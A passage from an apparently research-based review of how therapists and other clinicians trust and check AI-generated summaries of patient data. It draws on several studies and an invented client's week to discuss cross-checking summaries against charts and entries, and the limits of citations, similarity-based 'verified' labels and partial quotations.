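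Zou, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *MIND*, asked 16 licensed mental health clinicians to review two simulated patients on a similar dashboard, with six minutes for each. The dashboard shows short written insights, each with a button that opens the underlying data. Asked which designs helped them trust the system, four clinicians mentioned this button. One counsellor said she would generally trust the AI "as long as I can check the raw data myself". Another said, "I trust AI fully." Zou and colleagues report that most clinicians checked the raw data before reaching their own judgments, but that some tended to overtrust the system after only a few successes. They don't give a count of the checks, and asking which designs helped invites people to name one.

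Their results also raise a doubt about how much presentation affects trust. Each clinician used both the MIND dashboard and a plainer version that showed the same data in four separate tabs. They rated MIND much higher for revealing hidden insights (5.75 against 3.93 on a seven-point scale), but rated the two versions almost equally for trustworthiness (5.93 and 5.87). The more coherent presentation did not make these clinicians more trusting, although ratings near 6 left little room for an increase.

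An experiment with lay people tested more directly whether being able to check an answer is enough to reassure people. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 online participants ask a chatbot their own questions and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the citations were random, taken from answers to other people's questions. Participants trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones, though they trusted random citations less than relevant ones.

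Participants checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or about 10 per cent, and more than half of the people who saw citations never checked one. Even 10 per cent is a generous figure, because Ding and colleagues counted moving the mouse over a citation as a check, and this displayed only a web address. Participants had little at stake, whereas a therapist is responsible for a client. But the experiment shows that people can be reassured by sources they never look at, including sources unrelated to the answer.

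In the same experiment, participants gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. This can be consistent with P1's statement that checking built her trust, because people tend to check what they already doubt. Checked answers would then get lower ratings even if checking raised trust somewhat. Trust also depends on what people find. When participants checked random citations, they trusted those answers no more than answers with no citations (7.55 against 7.73, a difference that could easily be chance). If P1 had asked for the basis of a statement and received an irrelevant entry, her trust would presumably have fallen.

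Some evidence from clinical work suggests that ready trusters check less. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* surveyed healthcare professionals about AI-drafted documents such as discharge summaries and referral letters. Respondents said they checked an average of 70 per cent of the outputs line by line. Those with higher trust checked less completely, although 64 per cent of respondents had come across a clinically relevant error. The respondents were not psychotherapists reviewing homework, and they may have overstated how carefully they check.

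### Low stakes, experience and time

Both groups in the TheraTrack pilot considered the summaries low-risk, in contrast to chatbots that talk to clients directly, where a bad answer reaches the client before any therapist has seen it. P11, a therapist for ten years, said the tool just gave him a summary of the homework and was "not trying to replace the therapist". Wang and colleagues consider this the main reason for the high level of trust. In *Generative artificial intelligence in psychotherapy*, Blease, Hagström and colleagues (2026) found a similar distinction in written comments from 354 mental health professionals in 25 countries, who broadly accepted AI for documentation and for reflecting on cases but not for direct therapeutic work.

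The stakes depend on how a therapist uses the summary, even though it reaches the client only through her, and the therapists in the pilot had ambitious plans. P6, with 26 years of practice, wanted the data to help him make the most of a 50-minute session. P9 imagined learning from a summary that a client had repeated the same automatic thought for six months, and deciding to explore why it persisted. P13 would use information about sleep to decide whether a client needed advice on sleep habits. If the summary were wrong in any of these cases, the client would spend part of a session on the wrong problem. The danger would be much greater if a therapist relied on the summary's risk alerts to decide whether to ask about suicidal thoughts.

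This reasoning is circular. Therapists feel able to trust the tool because they see it as low-risk, and they see it as low-risk because they make the decisions. But their decisions protect the client from an error only if they notice the error, and people have less reason to look closely at something they consider harmless.

Experience seemed to affect what therapists wanted from the summaries. Wang and colleagues classed the nine therapists with more than three years of practice as seasoned and the other five as novices. The seasoned therapists mostly valued speed. P6, for example, wanted to reach the essential data faster and leave more time for higher-order thinking and for the client. The novices, such as P7, valued a second opinion that could confirm their interpretations. With so few people, the boundary is rough. P5, with four years of practice, counts as seasoned, but she wanted to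 make sure she had not missed anything, which sounds more like the novices.

Therapists in the pilot worried that newer clinicians would defer to the AI. P7 had recently dealt with a master's student who took whatever the book said as the truth, leaving no room for the client's experience. Someone still learning to form her own view of a case might treat a neatly organised summary the same way. The therapists Kuang and colleagues interviewed trusted themselves to use AI responsibly but were less sure about junior colleagues. Some of the professionals in Blease and colleagues' survey feared that routine use would erode clinical judgment.

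The concern is reasonable, but none of these studies measured whether novices defer more. If anything, the therapists quoted on trust in the TheraTrack pilot show the opposite pattern.

| Therapist | Years in practice | Earlier contact with AI | Her account of trusting the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 2 | Had only heard of it | Asks what a statement is based on, then decides whether she agrees |
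| P5 | 4 | Had experimented in mental health work, away from clients | Doesn't take the AI's word for it and looks at detailed logs |
| P7 | 1 | Had only heard of it | Compares the summary with what the client says |
| P3 | 18 | Had used it for general tasks | Had a very good first impression |
| P12 | 15 | Had used it for general tasks | Knows that it draws on the client's own data |
| P13 | 8 | Had used it for general tasks | Trusts it because raw data supports it |

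The three who described checking had between one and four years of practice, and the three who trusted readily had between eight and 18. Experienced therapists may feel sure that they would spot a mistake. The three who trusted readily had also all used AI for everyday tasks, which may have made them comfortable with it. Or Wang and colleagues may have picked these quotations simply because they were clear. Six people are too few to tell which explanation is right, and Wang and colleagues don't say how many of the 14 took each route or which of them gave the highest trust ratings.

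Deference and checking can also occur in the same person. A novice who uses a summary to confirm her own interpretation is checking diligently, but she is treating the summary as the standard, so if it is wrong, her new confidence is misplaced. Inexperience alone also doesn't explain the two clinicians whom Zou and colleagues singled out for overtrust. One had between one and three years of practice and the highest possible score for a positive attitude to AI. The other had more than ten years of practice and one of the lowest scores in the group.

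P14, who had one year of practice, expected her needs to change as she used TheraTrack. At first she needed the full, detailed summary "to really trust what the system was telling me". She thought she would later prefer a version with only the highlights, but might go back to the full one for a particularly complex case, where she would want the AI to show all its reasoning. She had used the tool for 20 minutes at most when she predicted this.

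P14's plan is a sensible way to calibrate trust. She would scrutinise the summaries more while getting to know them, less once they had proved reliable, and more again when a case was difficult. But the plan works only if she learns how accurate the summaries are in the meantime, and reading the full version every week won't teach her that unless she also compares it with the records. Even then, she could find no errors by chance. Suppose one summary in ten contains a serious error, and she checks ten of them carefully enough to catch any error. She would still have a 35 per cent chance of finding none, and might then switch to the highlights with more confidence in the summaries than their accuracy justifies.

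P14 has to recognise that the case has become complex before she knows to return to the full version. If Elias started to mention in his journal that he saw no point in going on with his degree, but the highlights reported only that he had completed four of his five assignments, she would see no reason to ask for more detail. She could guard against this by reading the full summary and some original entries at fixed intervals. The model also writes the full summary, so reading it does not replace reading what the client wrote.

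### Trust in the summary, or in one's own judgment

Wang and colleagues conclude that the therapists' confidence was often better described as trust in their own oversight than as trust in the model. On this view, when P1 says she trusts the summary, she means that she trusts herself to notice when it is wrong. This would explain how she could trust the tool while worrying about the AI's assumptions. The conclusion also fits P5, who refused to trust blindly, and P11, who stressed that the therapist was not being replaced. The therapists interviewed by Kuang and colleagues also tied their trust to their own control, but the two studies are not fully independent, because they share an author and a university and took place in the same months.

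The description fits the ready trusters less well. P3 cited her first impression, and P12 cited the data the AI draws on and how well it performs, which are reasons to believe the summary itself. Some therapists probably trusted the output while others trusted their own ability to correct it, and both would have counted as trust on the single survey question.

If the trust is in oversight, its calibration depends on how good that oversight is. For errors in what a summary states, a rough measure is the share of wrong statements the therapist checks multiplied by the share of those errors she recognises. In an invented example, a sceptic checks half of the wrong statements and recognises 80 per cent of the errors she checks, so she catches 40 per cent of the total. A colleague who recognises errors equally well but checks only one in ten of the wrong statements catches 8 per cent. Both may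 sincerely feel in control. These figures exclude omissions, which a therapist can discover only by reading the records or talking to the client.

The pilot did not test accuracy, so it measured none of these quantities. Elias's records were so complete that the therapists may never have faced the sparse or contradictory entries that would test their oversight. Each therapist had only one session, so they had no chance to adjust their trust after a summary proved unreliable. When they described checking summaries, they had just watched a demonstration of the checking features, and they were being interviewed by the team that had built them.

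A follow-up study could separate the two kinds of trust. Researchers could give therapists either an accurate summary of Elias's week or one with several planted errors, and either allow or block access to his entries. If therapists trust their own ability to check the summary, their trust ratings should drop when they can't reach the entries, even if the summary is accurate. Blocking access should matter much less if they trust the summary itself. If their trust is calibrated, it should be lower for the summary with errors, at least among those who can check. Researchers could also record which entries therapists opened, to see whether the ready trusters checked any.

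Interviews with 14 people can establish that therapists reason in certain ways, but they can't show how common each way is or how well it works. The most useful finding is that therapists used access to the sources for two purposes. P1 used it to decide about a particular statement, while P13 took it as a general reason to believe the summary. Both would say yes if a survey asked whether they value access to the client's data. A supervisor who wanted to know how far a therapist's trust rests on checking would learn more by asking the therapist when she last opened the original entries, and whether they said what the summary had led her to expect.

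## Checking a summary against charts and original entries

A therapist can check a summary against charts, the client's original entries, or both. Charts are quicker to read, but they show only what the client or a device has recorded as numbers. Entries take longer to read but can contain things missing from both the charts and the summary. The order of reading also matters, because a therapist who reads the summary first may then look only for evidence that it is right.

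### From a claim to a decision

To cross-check a summary, the therapist picks a claim from it, finds the relevant chart or entry, compares the two, and accepts, amends or rejects the claim.

The therapist rarely has time to check every claim, so she should check the ones that would change the session if she believed them. An error in Elias's step count matters little, but if the summary wrongly links his low mood to his sleep, he may spend twenty minutes discussing bedtimes. Checking only the claims that look odd is risky, because fabricated claims often fit the client well.

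It helps if the therapist decides what would count against a claim before she opens the record. Good days after short nights, or bad days after long ones, would count against the claim that Elias feels worse after short nights. She then compares the claim with every day in the period, including days the summary doesn't mention.

Suppose a summary states that Elias's mood was lower after short sleep, and that work stress caused it. These are his (invented) figures for the week:

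| Day | Sleep the night before (hours) | Mood that day (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 7.5 | 6 |
| Tuesday | 7 | 6 |
| Wednesday | 5 | 4 |
| Thursday | 5.5 | 6 |
| Friday | 7 | 5 |
| Saturday | 4.5 | 4 |
| Sunday | 7 | 6 |

If a short night means less than six hours of sleep, then Wednesday, Thursday and Saturday followed short nights. Elias's mood averaged 4.67 on those days and 5.75 on the other four, so the claim about sleep holds on average. But on Thursday, after 5.5 hours of sleep, he rated his mood at 6, the highest rating he gave that week. The therapist might amend the claim to "mood was low after two of the three short nights".

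Even the amended claim describes only this week. Randomly reassigning the seven mood ratings to the days would give the three days after short nights an average of 4.67 or less one time in seven. She would need several more weeks of data before telling Elias that his mood depends on his sleep.

She also has to know how the chart handles dates. Some software might file each night's sleep under the date the night began, which would put Wednesday's mood next to the sleep that came after it. Such a chart would have both figures for six days, and mood would average 5.0 on days with short sleep and 5.33 on the rest. The difference would shrink from about 1.1 points to 0.3, and she might reject a correct claim.

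The chart contains nothing about work, so she has to read what Elias wrote to judge whether work stress was the cause. If he complained about his advisor on Wednesday and Saturday, his two worst days, that fits the claim, but he may also have complained on Monday, when his mood was 6. Even if he complained only on the bad days, a poor night's sleep could have made him both sadder and more worried about work. If he wrote "I feel awful because of work", she would have his own explanation, which is worth discussing but could still be mistaken.

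The entries would support a weaker claim, that Elias wrote about his advisor on both of his worst days. She can reject the causal claim as it stands and ask him about it in the session, since he may know things he never recorded. Two of the art therapists in *TherAIssist* pointed out that the homework history held no emotional or behavioural data about how clients had made their pictures.

The summary also omits a journal entry from Thursday evening, in which Elias wrote, "I don't think any of this will get better, whatever I do." Nothing in the chart points to the entry, since he rated his mood at 6 that day. Checking each claim in the summary wouldn't lead the therapist to it either, because no claim refers to it. She might find it if she wondered why Thursday was an exception and opened that day's journal, but to find it reliably she has to read the week's entries, whatever the summary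 contains.

### Text beside a chart

Dashboards often place a summary next to the chart it describes, which makes checking easier but can also affect what people see in the chart. *Striking a Balance* (2022) found that readers of charts with added text included outside context from the text in their own conclusions about the data. A therapist who sees "work stress caused it" beside a falling mood line may later remember the chart as showing the effect of stress, although it showed only the fall in mood.

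Titles can have a similar effect. *What is the message?* (2023) describes research by Kong and colleagues in which people tended to remember a chart's message as its title gave it, even when the chart contradicted the title. According to *Towards Understanding How Readers Integrate Charts and Captions* (2021), a title can influence what people remember of a chart even if they have forgotten the title. These findings come from research on readers in general, and therapists who know a client may be harder to sway. Still, looking at the chart before reading the text beside it takes little effort.

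### Reading the records first or the summary first

In the TheraTrack pilot by Wang and colleagues, P13 read the charts before the summary. A therapist who starts with the summary may read that Elias's mood was lower after short sleep, check Wednesday and Saturday, see two ratings of 4, and stop there. She would be more likely to notice Thursday if she started with the chart.

In *First Impressions*, an unrelated team (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of order on shoppers. They had 278 people in the United States judge four products, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants rated each product after reading its description, again after reading either an AI summary of customer reviews or some of the reviews themselves, and a third time after reading the other. The researchers varied whether the summary and the reviews were positive or negative, so the two sometimes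 conflicted.

The AI summary had more influence on people who read it before the reviews. The reviews had about the same influence whether people read them first or second, and only the reviews could overturn a first impression. Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful than the summary, and often underestimated how much the summary had affected them. Negative summaries changed opinions more than positive ones.

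If therapists respond the same way, reading Elias's entries after the summary could still change a therapist's mind, but reading them first would reduce the summary's influence on her. She would also be a poor judge of how much the summary had influenced her. But the shoppers had little at stake and were forming opinions about products they had never used. The experiment also measured influence, not mistakes.

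Making the summary less prominent on the screen may do little to reduce its influence. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed mock search results on disputed health topics to 2,004 people. Summaries at the top shifted attitudes more than summaries in the middle, but position explained only about 0.4 per cent of the variation in attitudes. Position had no significant effect on what people intended to do or which policies they supported.

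A trial with physicians complicates the case for reading the records first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 physicians written cases to diagnose using a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's opinion before forming their own, and the other saw it afterwards and could revise their answers. The first group scored 85 per cent and the second 82 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the physicians who saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and the next steps, by 8.9 percentage points.

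In this trial, following the AI was usually a good idea because it scored 87 per cent on its own, while physicians who had only conventional resources, such as medical databases, scored 75 per cent. Favouring a first opinion helps if that opinion is usually right. The averages don't show what happened when the AI was wrong. Among physicians who consulted it second, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Nobody has measured the accuracy of TheraTrack's summaries, so a therapist can't assume that favouring them would help her in the same way. Both groups of physicians also had the full case in front of them, whereas a therapist who starts with the summary may never read the journal.

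Physicians' diagnoses also influenced the AI's. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found that the AI's own list included all three of a physician's initial diagnoses in 48 per cent of the cases in which the physician had given it those diagnoses beforehand, and in 3 per cent of the cases in which the AI had gone first. A therapist who forms her own view from the records should therefore not share it with the AI at first. If she tells the chat assistant that Elias seems afraid of his advisor and then asks for its reading of his week, its agreement is little evidence that she is right.

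### Sixteen cardiac professionals and a year of data

In *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data*, Pakianathan, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) studied people checking summaries against charts in a setting closer to the therapist's. The 16 participants worked in cardiac rehabilitation and advised patients on physical activity. None was a psychotherapist, and the records contained no journals. But like a therapist with a dashboard, the participants had a few minutes to make sense of months of readings on sleep, activity and other measures.

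Each participant reviewed a year of data for each of six invented patients and adjusted each patient's exercise plan. The dashboard showed only charts for three of the patients, and for the other three it added short summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, one beside each chart and one covering everything.

Many participants read the summary first and then looked at particular charts to confirm details. One expected this to save time because "my eyes would be more focused on confirming it". This is an efficient way to check what a summary states, but it gives little chance of noticing what the summary leaves out. Another participant, P8, would consider skipping the raw data entirely if the system's chat assistant were available.

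Fifteen of the 16 participants found the summaries valuable for coping with the amount of information. Their workload scores were slightly lower with summaries (24.53) than without (27.40), but the difference was not statistically significant. Pakianathan and colleagues note that the sessions had no strict time limit, which may have hidden some of the reduction in workload, and that 16 people are too few to detect a small effect.

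Participants' trust in the summaries averaged 4.27 out of 5 and had a correlation of 0.46 with their confidence in their finished exercise plans. Pakianathan and colleagues infer from this that people who trusted the summaries more also relied on them more. The correlation can't establish that, because confidence in a plan isn't a measure of reliance, and some people give high ratings to everything. Average confidence was nearly the same with summaries (4.38) as without them (4.27). Nobody scored the plans, so we can't tell whether the more confident participants made better ones.

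One participant, P12, did catch an error in a summary, which described a patient's blood pressure as stage one or stage two hypertension when the readings were not in that range. The model applied the wrong label even though the prompt had given it the correct cut-offs. P12 went on to describe the summaries as helpful overall. Pakianathan and colleagues don't report how many summaries contained a mistake like this, so the share of errors that participants caught is unknown.

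After the study, the researchers checked the model's arithmetic. They generated 35 new summaries for the same invented patients and compared 184 averages with the true values. The mean difference was 3.96 per cent, but the median was only 0.47 per cent, so most averages were nearly exact and a few were far off. The largest differences were in minutes of moderate and vigorous activity, at over 10 per cent on average. Differences for sleep duration and blood pressure were below 1 per cent. The researchers also checked 25 ranges, such as the lowest and highest reading in a period, and all were correct.

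Elias averaged 6.2 hours of sleep in the invented week, so an error of 4 per cent would be about 15 minutes, which would hardly change a session. But a summary can have accurate averages and still be wrong. The blood pressure averages were among the most accurate, so comparing them with the chart would probably not have exposed the wrong label. To catch it, a reader had to know which readings count as hypertension. A physician in the trial by Everett and colleagues caught a similar mistake when the AI stated that a patient had a fever. The recorded temperature was 99.6°F, and a fever starts at 100.4°F.

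The same problem could occur with a questionnaire. A summary might report Elias's depression score correctly but call it severe when it falls in the moderate range. The therapist would need to check the number against the chart and the label against the questionnaire's published cut-offs.

One of the cardiac participants, P16, trusted AI a lot with descriptive statistics such as averages but would probably not ask it about correlations. That distinction is sensible in therapy too. In the summary of Elias's week, the sleep figures are most likely to be right, so the explanation of his mood deserves more of the therapist's time.

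### MIND: text first, with charts on demand

The MIND dashboard by Zou and colleagues separates calculation from writing. They designed it over two months with three psychiatrists and two psychologists. These experts found the early versions, which were mostly charts, overwhelming. They were less familiar with charts than with text, and one psychiatrist said that clinicians often have only about five minutes to review a patient. They asked for short written statements, with charts available when needed, and for links to the raw data so that clinicians could verify and challenge the system's output.

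MIND generates its statements using fixed rules and a language model. The software runs conventional statistical tests for changes since the last session, trends, and unusual days, then puts each result into a template, such as "average sleep decreased from X to Y." GPT-4.1 also searches the data for extremes and differences, using a tool that fetches the actual values to make invented ones less likely. The model then combines these facts into "insights" of fewer than 15 words and rewrites them for clinicians.

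This design should make wrong numbers less common than if a model did all the calculations. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that errors can still enter later, when the model combines facts that have no clinical connection or changes the meaning of facts when rewriting them. A chart is a good check on the numbers but a weaker one on these later steps. Each insight states a fact and then what it implies about the patient. MIND prints the implication in bold, which draws attention to the part that a chart is least able to confirm.

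The panel behind each insight shows the supporting facts, each beside a chart, and highlights relevant passages in the clinician's notes and session transcripts. Clinicians can quickly check whether the evidence exists. But the model selected that evidence to support the insight, so a clinician who reads only the highlighted material may miss evidence against it. Clinicians who have time can read the full history of notes in the same panel.

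When Zou and colleagues compared MIND with the plainer, tabbed dashboard, all 16 clinicians preferred MIND. They rated it higher for saving time (6.25 against 4.69 on a seven-point scale) and for supporting clinical decisions (5.68 against 4.62). Ratings for clinical relevance were identical at 6.13, and workload didn't differ significantly. Both dashboards used the same software to analyse the data, so the study compared two ways of presenting AI output and can't show whether clinicians do better with that output than without it.

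That may also be why the two dashboards received nearly equal trust ratings. If both drew on the same facts, there was little reason to trust one more than the other.

The higher ratings don't show that MIND made anyone more accurate. The rating for "supporting clinical decisions" came from asking clinicians whether reviewing the data had increased their confidence in their assessment. For hidden insights, they were asked whether the dashboard had helped them notice important patterns that weren't obvious, but nobody tested whether those patterns were real. Each clinician ended by summarising the patient aloud, but the researchers had said they would not grade the quality of these reviews.

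The clinicians may also have had few errors to find. Before the study, two experts from the design team reviewed batches of MIND's output and flagged insights that the raw data didn't clearly support. The researchers then revised the software until both experts approved the content. This was sensible preparation for testing the design, and it shows that people can find unsupported statements when asked to look for them. But it is little evidence of what a clinician would notice in six minutes with unreviewed output.

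### Which check catches which error

Each way of checking can expose only some kinds of error. The table below shows what a therapist could find with each one if she reads carefully.

| Error in the summary | Chart | Entry behind the claim | All the week's entries | Asking the client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong average or count | Yes | Rarely | Yes, but slowly | Rarely |
| Right score, wrong label | Only if it shows the cut-offs | No | No | No |
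| Event placed on the wrong day | Sometimes | Usually | Usually | Often |
| Invented event | No | Yes, since there is no such entry | Yes | Yes |
| Unsupported cause | No | Often | Often | Often |
| Too much weight on one vivid remark | No | No | Yes | Often |
| Hopeless journal entry left out | No | No | Yes | Only if she asks about hopelessness |
| Worksheet left on paper | No | No | No | Yes |

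Charts are most useful for checking numbers, which the cardiac study found most summaries got right. To find omissions and misplaced emphasis, a therapist needs to read entries that the summary doesn't point to, which may be feasible for a single week. If Elias's journal runs to 600 words, the therapist could read it in about three minutes, glance at the sleep and mood chart, and form her own view before opening the summary. In a five-minute review, that would leave perhaps a minute to check the claim most likely to change the session.

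She couldn't do this for a claim about a longer period, for instance that Elias has had the same automatic thought for six months. Instead, she could pick a few dates herself, spread over the whole period, and read his thought records for those days. If she read only the entries that the summary mentions, she would miss any weeks in which the thought didn't appear.

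## Asking for sources and following links back to the record

A therapist checking a claim about six months of thought records may have to search through many entries. Software can shorten the search in two ways. She can ask the system which records a statement is based on (a source query), or click a link that opens the record directly from the statement (a source link). Both methods take her to an entry within seconds, but that entry may support only part of the statement, or may not have influenced what the model wrote.

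### Putting a question to TheraTrack

Wang and colleagues built both tools into TheraTrack. Therapists can open Elias's original entries from the summary, and they can ask the chat assistant questions in ordinary language. The assistant's reply starts with a block of "relevant raw data", followed by an AI-generated explanation, so the therapist reads what Elias recorded before she reads the model's interpretation.

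According to the published prompt, the raw-data block appears only if the therapist asked for it in her settings. The model writes the block itself, under an instruction to list the directly relevant data without interpreting them, and it could select the wrong entries or copy them incorrectly. If she asks how Elias slept on Wednesday night, the "raw" data may be an average for the whole period, since the model never receives the nightly figures. To be sure of reading what Elias recorded, she has to open the record itself.

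P1, one of the sceptics in the pilot, liked being able to ask what information the AI had used to make a connection. The assistant can't reliably report this, because its prompt contains the therapist's question, her preferences and the client's data, but not the summary she is asking about or any record of how the model produced it. If P1 asks why the summary attributed Elias's low mood to work stress, the assistant can only search his data for entries that would support the claim. She can use these to decide whether she agrees, as she wanted to, but she might get the same reply if the model had originally based the claim on something else.

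The assistant runs a new search for each question, so the wording affects which entries it finds. If a therapist asks "Which entries show that work stress lowered his mood?", the assistant may list only entries that fit. A better question would be "On which days did Elias mention his advisor, and how did he rate his mood on each of them?", because the answer might include good days as well as bad ones. The assistant's prompt includes an instruction to report conflicting evidence neutrally, but no instruction to look for it.

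It is also unclear how TheraTrack chooses the entries behind its source links. Wang and colleagues write that every claim links back to the original material. But the summary prompt instructs the model to name a source only for signs of risk, and they don't explain how the software finds the entries for other claims.

### What a source can show about the model

The best evidence of what the model received is a log, which is a stored copy of the records and instructions the software sent to it. If a journal entry isn't in the log, the summary can't be based on that entry. But a log covering several months might contain a hundred entries, and it wouldn't show which of them led to a particular sentence in the summary.

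Software can also search the records after the summary is written and attach the passage that best fits each sentence. That passage can show that the sentence is right but not how the model produced it, because the software would pick the same passage if the model had guessed correctly.

Finally, the model can cite sources as it writes or explain a sentence when asked. It generates these citations and explanations the same way as the rest of its text, so they may not show what actually influenced the sentence, even though they look like a report of its reasoning.

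*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) separates two properties of a citation. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also influenced what the model wrote. In the paper's example, a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany. If the answer came from its training and the model then cited a document that happens to agree, the citation is correct but not faithful. The model might even cite a document about Berlin's nightlife because it contains the word "Berlin". Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation, and in their experiment it affected up to 57 per cent of citations.

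Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with an added control and a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. The model answered questions from five passages and cited one of them for each sentence. The researchers then copied four words from one of its sentences to the end of a passage it hadn't cited, and asked the question again. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in a Batman film, citing an article about Ledger. After the researchers added four words of this answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, even though the article about Ledger was still available.

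The citation moved to the altered passage for 9 to 15 per cent of sentences on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9 per cent on a set based on other web pages. The test measures how often a decoy attracts a citation, not how often citations are unfaithful in ordinary use. Qwen2.5-7B is also a small model from 2024. But decoys can occur naturally in a journal. If Elias mentions his advisor in twenty entries, a model might cite one that shares the summary's wording instead of the one that describes the event.

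If a therapist only wants to know whether a particular statement is true, a correct citation is enough. When she is deciding how far to trust the next summary, it matters more whether the citation is faithful, meaning that the model based the statement on the cited entry. Suppose the model assumes that stressed students usually sleep badly and writes that Elias does, and the software then finds an entry about a bad night. The statement is true and the link supports it. But if the next client is a stressed student who sleeps well, the same assumption would produce a fabrication, and checking Elias's summary would not have alerted the therapist to that risk.

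### Click-to-inspect, and why similar wording is not proof

*Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) describes a design in which every sentence of a medical summary is a link. When a clinician clicks a sentence, the software opens the note it came from, scrolls to the matching sentence and highlights it.

The software knows which note to open because it keeps track of the note behind each summary sentence. To find the right place in the note, it relies on matching. It splits the note into sentences, and a model called all-mpnet-base-v2 turns each one into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Sentences about similar things get similar vectors. The software then compares the vector of the summary sentence, *a*, with the vector of each sentence in the note, *b*, using a measure called cosine similarity:

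similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. Dividing by the vectors' lengths means only their directions count. The similarity is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, as they might be for two unrelated sentences. The software picks the sentence in the note with the highest score and classes the summary sentence as "verified" if that score is at least 0.70. It classes lower-scoring summary sentences as unverified, but the clinician can still click on them. Parambath and colleagues chose 0.70 through an internal review by clinicians and acknowledge that they did not formally validate it.

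Calling a high similarity score "verified" is misleading. Suppose Elias writes in his journal, "I had no panic attacks this week", and the summary states that he had panic attacks this week. The two sentences have the same topic and nearly the same words, so their vectors may be very similar. The software could then label a false statement "verified" based on an entry that contradicts it.

This weakness is common in models that turn text into vectors. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) concludes that even leading models have limited awareness of negation. *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain* (2021) reports a small, older test in which sentence pairs that differed by a negation received higher similarity scores, on average, than pairs that experts had rated as highly similar in meaning.

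A therapist who clicked the link would see "no panic attacks" highlighted and could spot the mistake at once. If the screen displayed "verified" and she took it as proof, she would have no reason to click.

The software can also label a true statement as unverified. "Elias's mood was lower after short nights" summarises a week of ratings, and probably no single sentence in his records closely matches it. Parambath and colleagues largely avoid this problem because their system builds each summary sentence from a single note. A summary of homework is useful mainly because it combines entries, so a therapist would often need links to several entries.

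Parambath and colleagues tested the interface in half-hour video sessions with 46 medical students, residents and senior physicians, only one of whom worked in psychiatry. The participants read AI summaries of two invented patients, one with an ankle injury and one with several years of outpatient care. Their mean score on the System Usability Scale, a standard ten-item questionnaire, was 86.25 out of 100. When asked how likely they were to recommend the interface, 22 gave a 9 or 10 and six gave a 6 or less. Participants liked that they could check only the important or surprising statements, without scrolling through long notes. One said that seeing the exact line "makes it much easier to trust the summary".

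In the test, clinicians found such links convenient. Parambath and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether participants noticed errors, how long a check took, or whether participants judged the evidence correctly. The links made it easier for clinicians to trust the summaries, but nobody knows whether that trust better matched the summaries' accuracy. The researchers also had a financial interest in the result, since all three hold equity in Abstractive Health, the company that developed the interface, and Pulpo and Hartman cofounded it.

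### Exact quotations that support only part of a claim

A system can have the model quote its evidence as it writes, instead of matching sentences afterwards. The reader then sees the supporting words beside the claim, and a simple program can confirm that they occur in the source. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested how well 14 language models from six companies quote evidence this way.

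The models answered 222 questions that an AI had generated from four clinical guidelines on blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and the prevention of heart disease. Every model received the same relevant guideline sections and an instruction to attach a word-for-word quotation to each clinical claim. A program checked the quotations against the source, and then another language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, judged whether they supported every point in the claim. On a sample of 70 cases, its judgments closely matched those of each of two human judges, who both co-wrote the paper.

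Zhang and colleagues also had DeepSeek search the sections for evidence missing from the quotations. The table shows the results for seven of the models, as percentages of all of each model's claims.

| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Claims fully supported by their quotations | Claims fully supported after searching the sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
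| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3 | 13.2 | 29.3 |

Most models could quote accurately, but their quotations often supported only part of the claim. Claude Opus 5, for instance, wrote that a patient should be told about taking low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia. The quotation supported the dose and the purpose but didn't mention the twelfth week. This model gave exact quotations for 645 claims. The quotations only partly supported 399 of these claims, didn't support two, and contradicted none.

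The last column shows that the missing evidence was usually in the text the model had read but hadn't quoted, so the figure of 37.1 per cent doesn't mean that the other claims were false. Claude Opus 5 also tended to write long sentences, which contain more points to support, but it scored lower than GPT-5.4 on short sentences too. In two repeat runs it reached about 43 per cent. When Zhang and colleagues changed the prompt to require support for every point, most models improved, but a gap remained.

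A partial quotation is risky for a therapist because it looks complete. A summary might state that Elias felt low on Wednesday after a poor night because of conflict with his advisor, and quote his journal: "Meeting with my advisor was awful." The quotation is accurate, but it supports only the claim that the meeting went badly. The therapist can confirm the poor night and the low mood from the chart, but the cause remains unsupported. Unless she checks each claim separately, she may accept the cause along with the rest.

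Zhang and colleagues looked for claims that turned an association into a cause, and found no more than five for any model. That is little reassurance about therapy, because guidelines are carefully edited and spell out their recommendations, while in a client's journal the model often has to make the connections itself. The researchers also knew that the guidelines contained an answer to each question, and they describe their set-up as close to a best case.

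### What physicians did after reading the sources

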